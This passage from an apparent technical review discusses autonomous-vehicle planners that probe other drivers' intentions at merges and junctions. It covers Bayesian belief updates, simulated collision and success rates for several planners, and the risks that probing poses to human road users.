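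*INTERACT* avoids only half of the criticism of joint planning. It forecasts a single reaction to each intention, so if it predicts that the driver in the merge will yield, the chance that they won't doesn't affect the score. *INTERACT* is close to what Hagedorn and colleagues define as plan-then-predict, which they consider prone to overconfidence.

An experiment by Mustafa and colleagues shows why the missing reactions may matter. Their planner also uses SMART, but averages over several reactions to each ego plan. They compared it with a version that had the same components but used only the most likely reaction. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

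| Test (20 runs per planner) | Collisions, several reactions | Collisions, likeliest reaction only |
|---|---|---|
| Merging from a slip road | 0 | 4 |
| Left turn across traffic | 0 | 2 |

The difference between six collisions in 40 runs and none in 40 is unlikely to be chance, although the samples are small. In the left turns, the planner that considered several reactions also got stuck less often, in 5% of runs compared with 20%. Neither version assumes a shared objective, so the results are fairly direct evidence that treating a reaction as certain is dangerous by itself.

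### Learning about a driver by probing

Edging over is useful partly because it gives the other driver something to react to. Suppose p starts at 30%. Of the drivers who will yield, 80% brake within half a second of seeing the ego vehicle move, and 10% of the others slow down for reasons of their own. If the car brakes, then

P(yield | brakes) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

so p drops to about 5%. That is still above the 1% at which merging at once becomes better than edging over, so the ego vehicle should keep watching. A second, independent sign of braking would bring p down to about 0.7%. If the car doesn't brake in the first half-second, p rises to 66%.

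Several planners choose their movements partly to learn about other drivers. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) presents one that tracks the probability that a driver is cooperative, neutral or aggressive, and favours movements that should make those probabilities less even. In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, it succeeded in 96% of lane merges and 94% of crossings at a junction without signals, compared with 92% and 88% for the best of three rival planners.

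The simulated drivers in this test always reacted predictably to a probe, which makes probing look more informative than it would be with human drivers. Chakravarty and colleagues also report crashes in dense, fast traffic, where the ego vehicle had little room to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and committed to an unsafe path.

How the planner combines its options may be another weakness. It computes a control for each kind of driver, then averages the controls, weighted by probability. If the car should speed up for a cooperative driver and brake for an aggressive one, and both are equally likely, it could end up doing neither.

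A planner also has to know when to stop probing. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) handle this with one number. Their planner describes a driver's character by a single hidden value and keeps an estimate of it with variance V. It then computes

clarity = 1 / (1 + V)

When clarity is low, the planner adds λ × (1 − clarity) to a plan's cost, which favours movements that should reduce V. It also adds κV to the usual minimum safety margin. Both additions shrink as the car learns about the driver, and it proceeds with the merge.

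Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much extra cost the planner will incur to gain information. Let J be the cost of a plan without the information term, and let A be the plan's average future value of 1 − clarity. The planner minimises J + λA, so it chooses a plan with a higher J than the minimum only if a lower λA makes up the difference. Since A lies between zero and the current value of 1 − clarity, the extra cost is at most λ times that current value, plus any solver error. This limits the average cost of probing but doesn't rule out a collision, because the planner can violate its safety margin by incurring a penalty.

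They ran 5,000 simulations, which works out at 500 for each of five planners in each of two scenarios.

| Planner | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Junction: success | Junction: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| D-MPPI, probes | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| ID-SMPC, probes | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| AIG-MPC, probes with a fixed safety margin | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
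| RA-MPPI, doesn't probe | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

The new planner had six collisions in the merges and D-MPPI had seven, so the test can't show which is safer. The gap between these two and RA-MPPI is more convincing evidence of a real difference. But AIG-MPC also probes and did hardly better than RA-MPPI, so probing alone doesn't explain the gap. Even the best planner collided about once in 83 merges. That rate would be disastrous on a road, though the simulations deliberately started with the cars close to a conflict.

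A second set of 2,880 runs tested simplified versions of the planner. One treated its best guess about the driver as certain and collided in 5.6% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the full planner, which again suggests that false certainty causes crashes. A version with a fixed safety margin had the fewest collisions, at 0.5%, so the full planner's main benefit over simple caution was speed. The full planner took 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.9 seconds for the fixed-margin version.

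The planner relies on V, its estimate of its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues assume that V is accurate and that a driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter, and they tested the planner with only one other car at a time. If the other car slows for traffic ahead, the planner may wrongly conclude that its driver is cooperative. V would then fall, and because V controls both probing and the safety margin, this one mistake would make the planner stop probing and reduce its margin at the same time.

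Computation time is a problem here too. The planner was meant to act every 0.1 seconds, but it took 0.32 seconds to solve the merge and 0.65 seconds to solve the junction. D-MPPI took 0.08 seconds in the merge.

### What probing does to the other driver

None of these probing tests involved human drivers, so they can't show how people would respond to a car edging towards them. Some might brake hard or swerve. With p at 30%, edging over saves the ego vehicle an average of 2.5 compared with waiting. If one probe in 40 caused a crash with a cost of 100, that saving would disappear. The people in the other car, or a motorcyclist behind it, would bear much of the risk and get none of the benefit.

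A probe can also put pressure on the other driver. In one of Chakravarty and colleagues' examples, two cars reach a junction together and neither has priority. The ego vehicle makes small forward movements, and the other driver takes them as a commitment to go first and yields. This avoids a deadlock, but the ego vehicle has influenced the driver's decision as well as learned about it.

Gentler probes would reduce these risks. The ego vehicle could signal first, stay inside its own lane, and probe only when the other driver has plenty of time to respond. But it would learn less from each probe, because a driver can easily ignore a car that is only signalling. Moving slowly isn't enough by itself, since the Google car was travelling at only 3 km/h when it collided with a bus.

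Probing may also become less effective as drivers get used to it. If the ego vehicle always backs out in time, the other driver's cost is 0 for refusing and still 3 for yielding, so only a considerate driver would let it in. If enough drivers worked this out, p could rise above 80%, and the ego vehicle would do better to wait.
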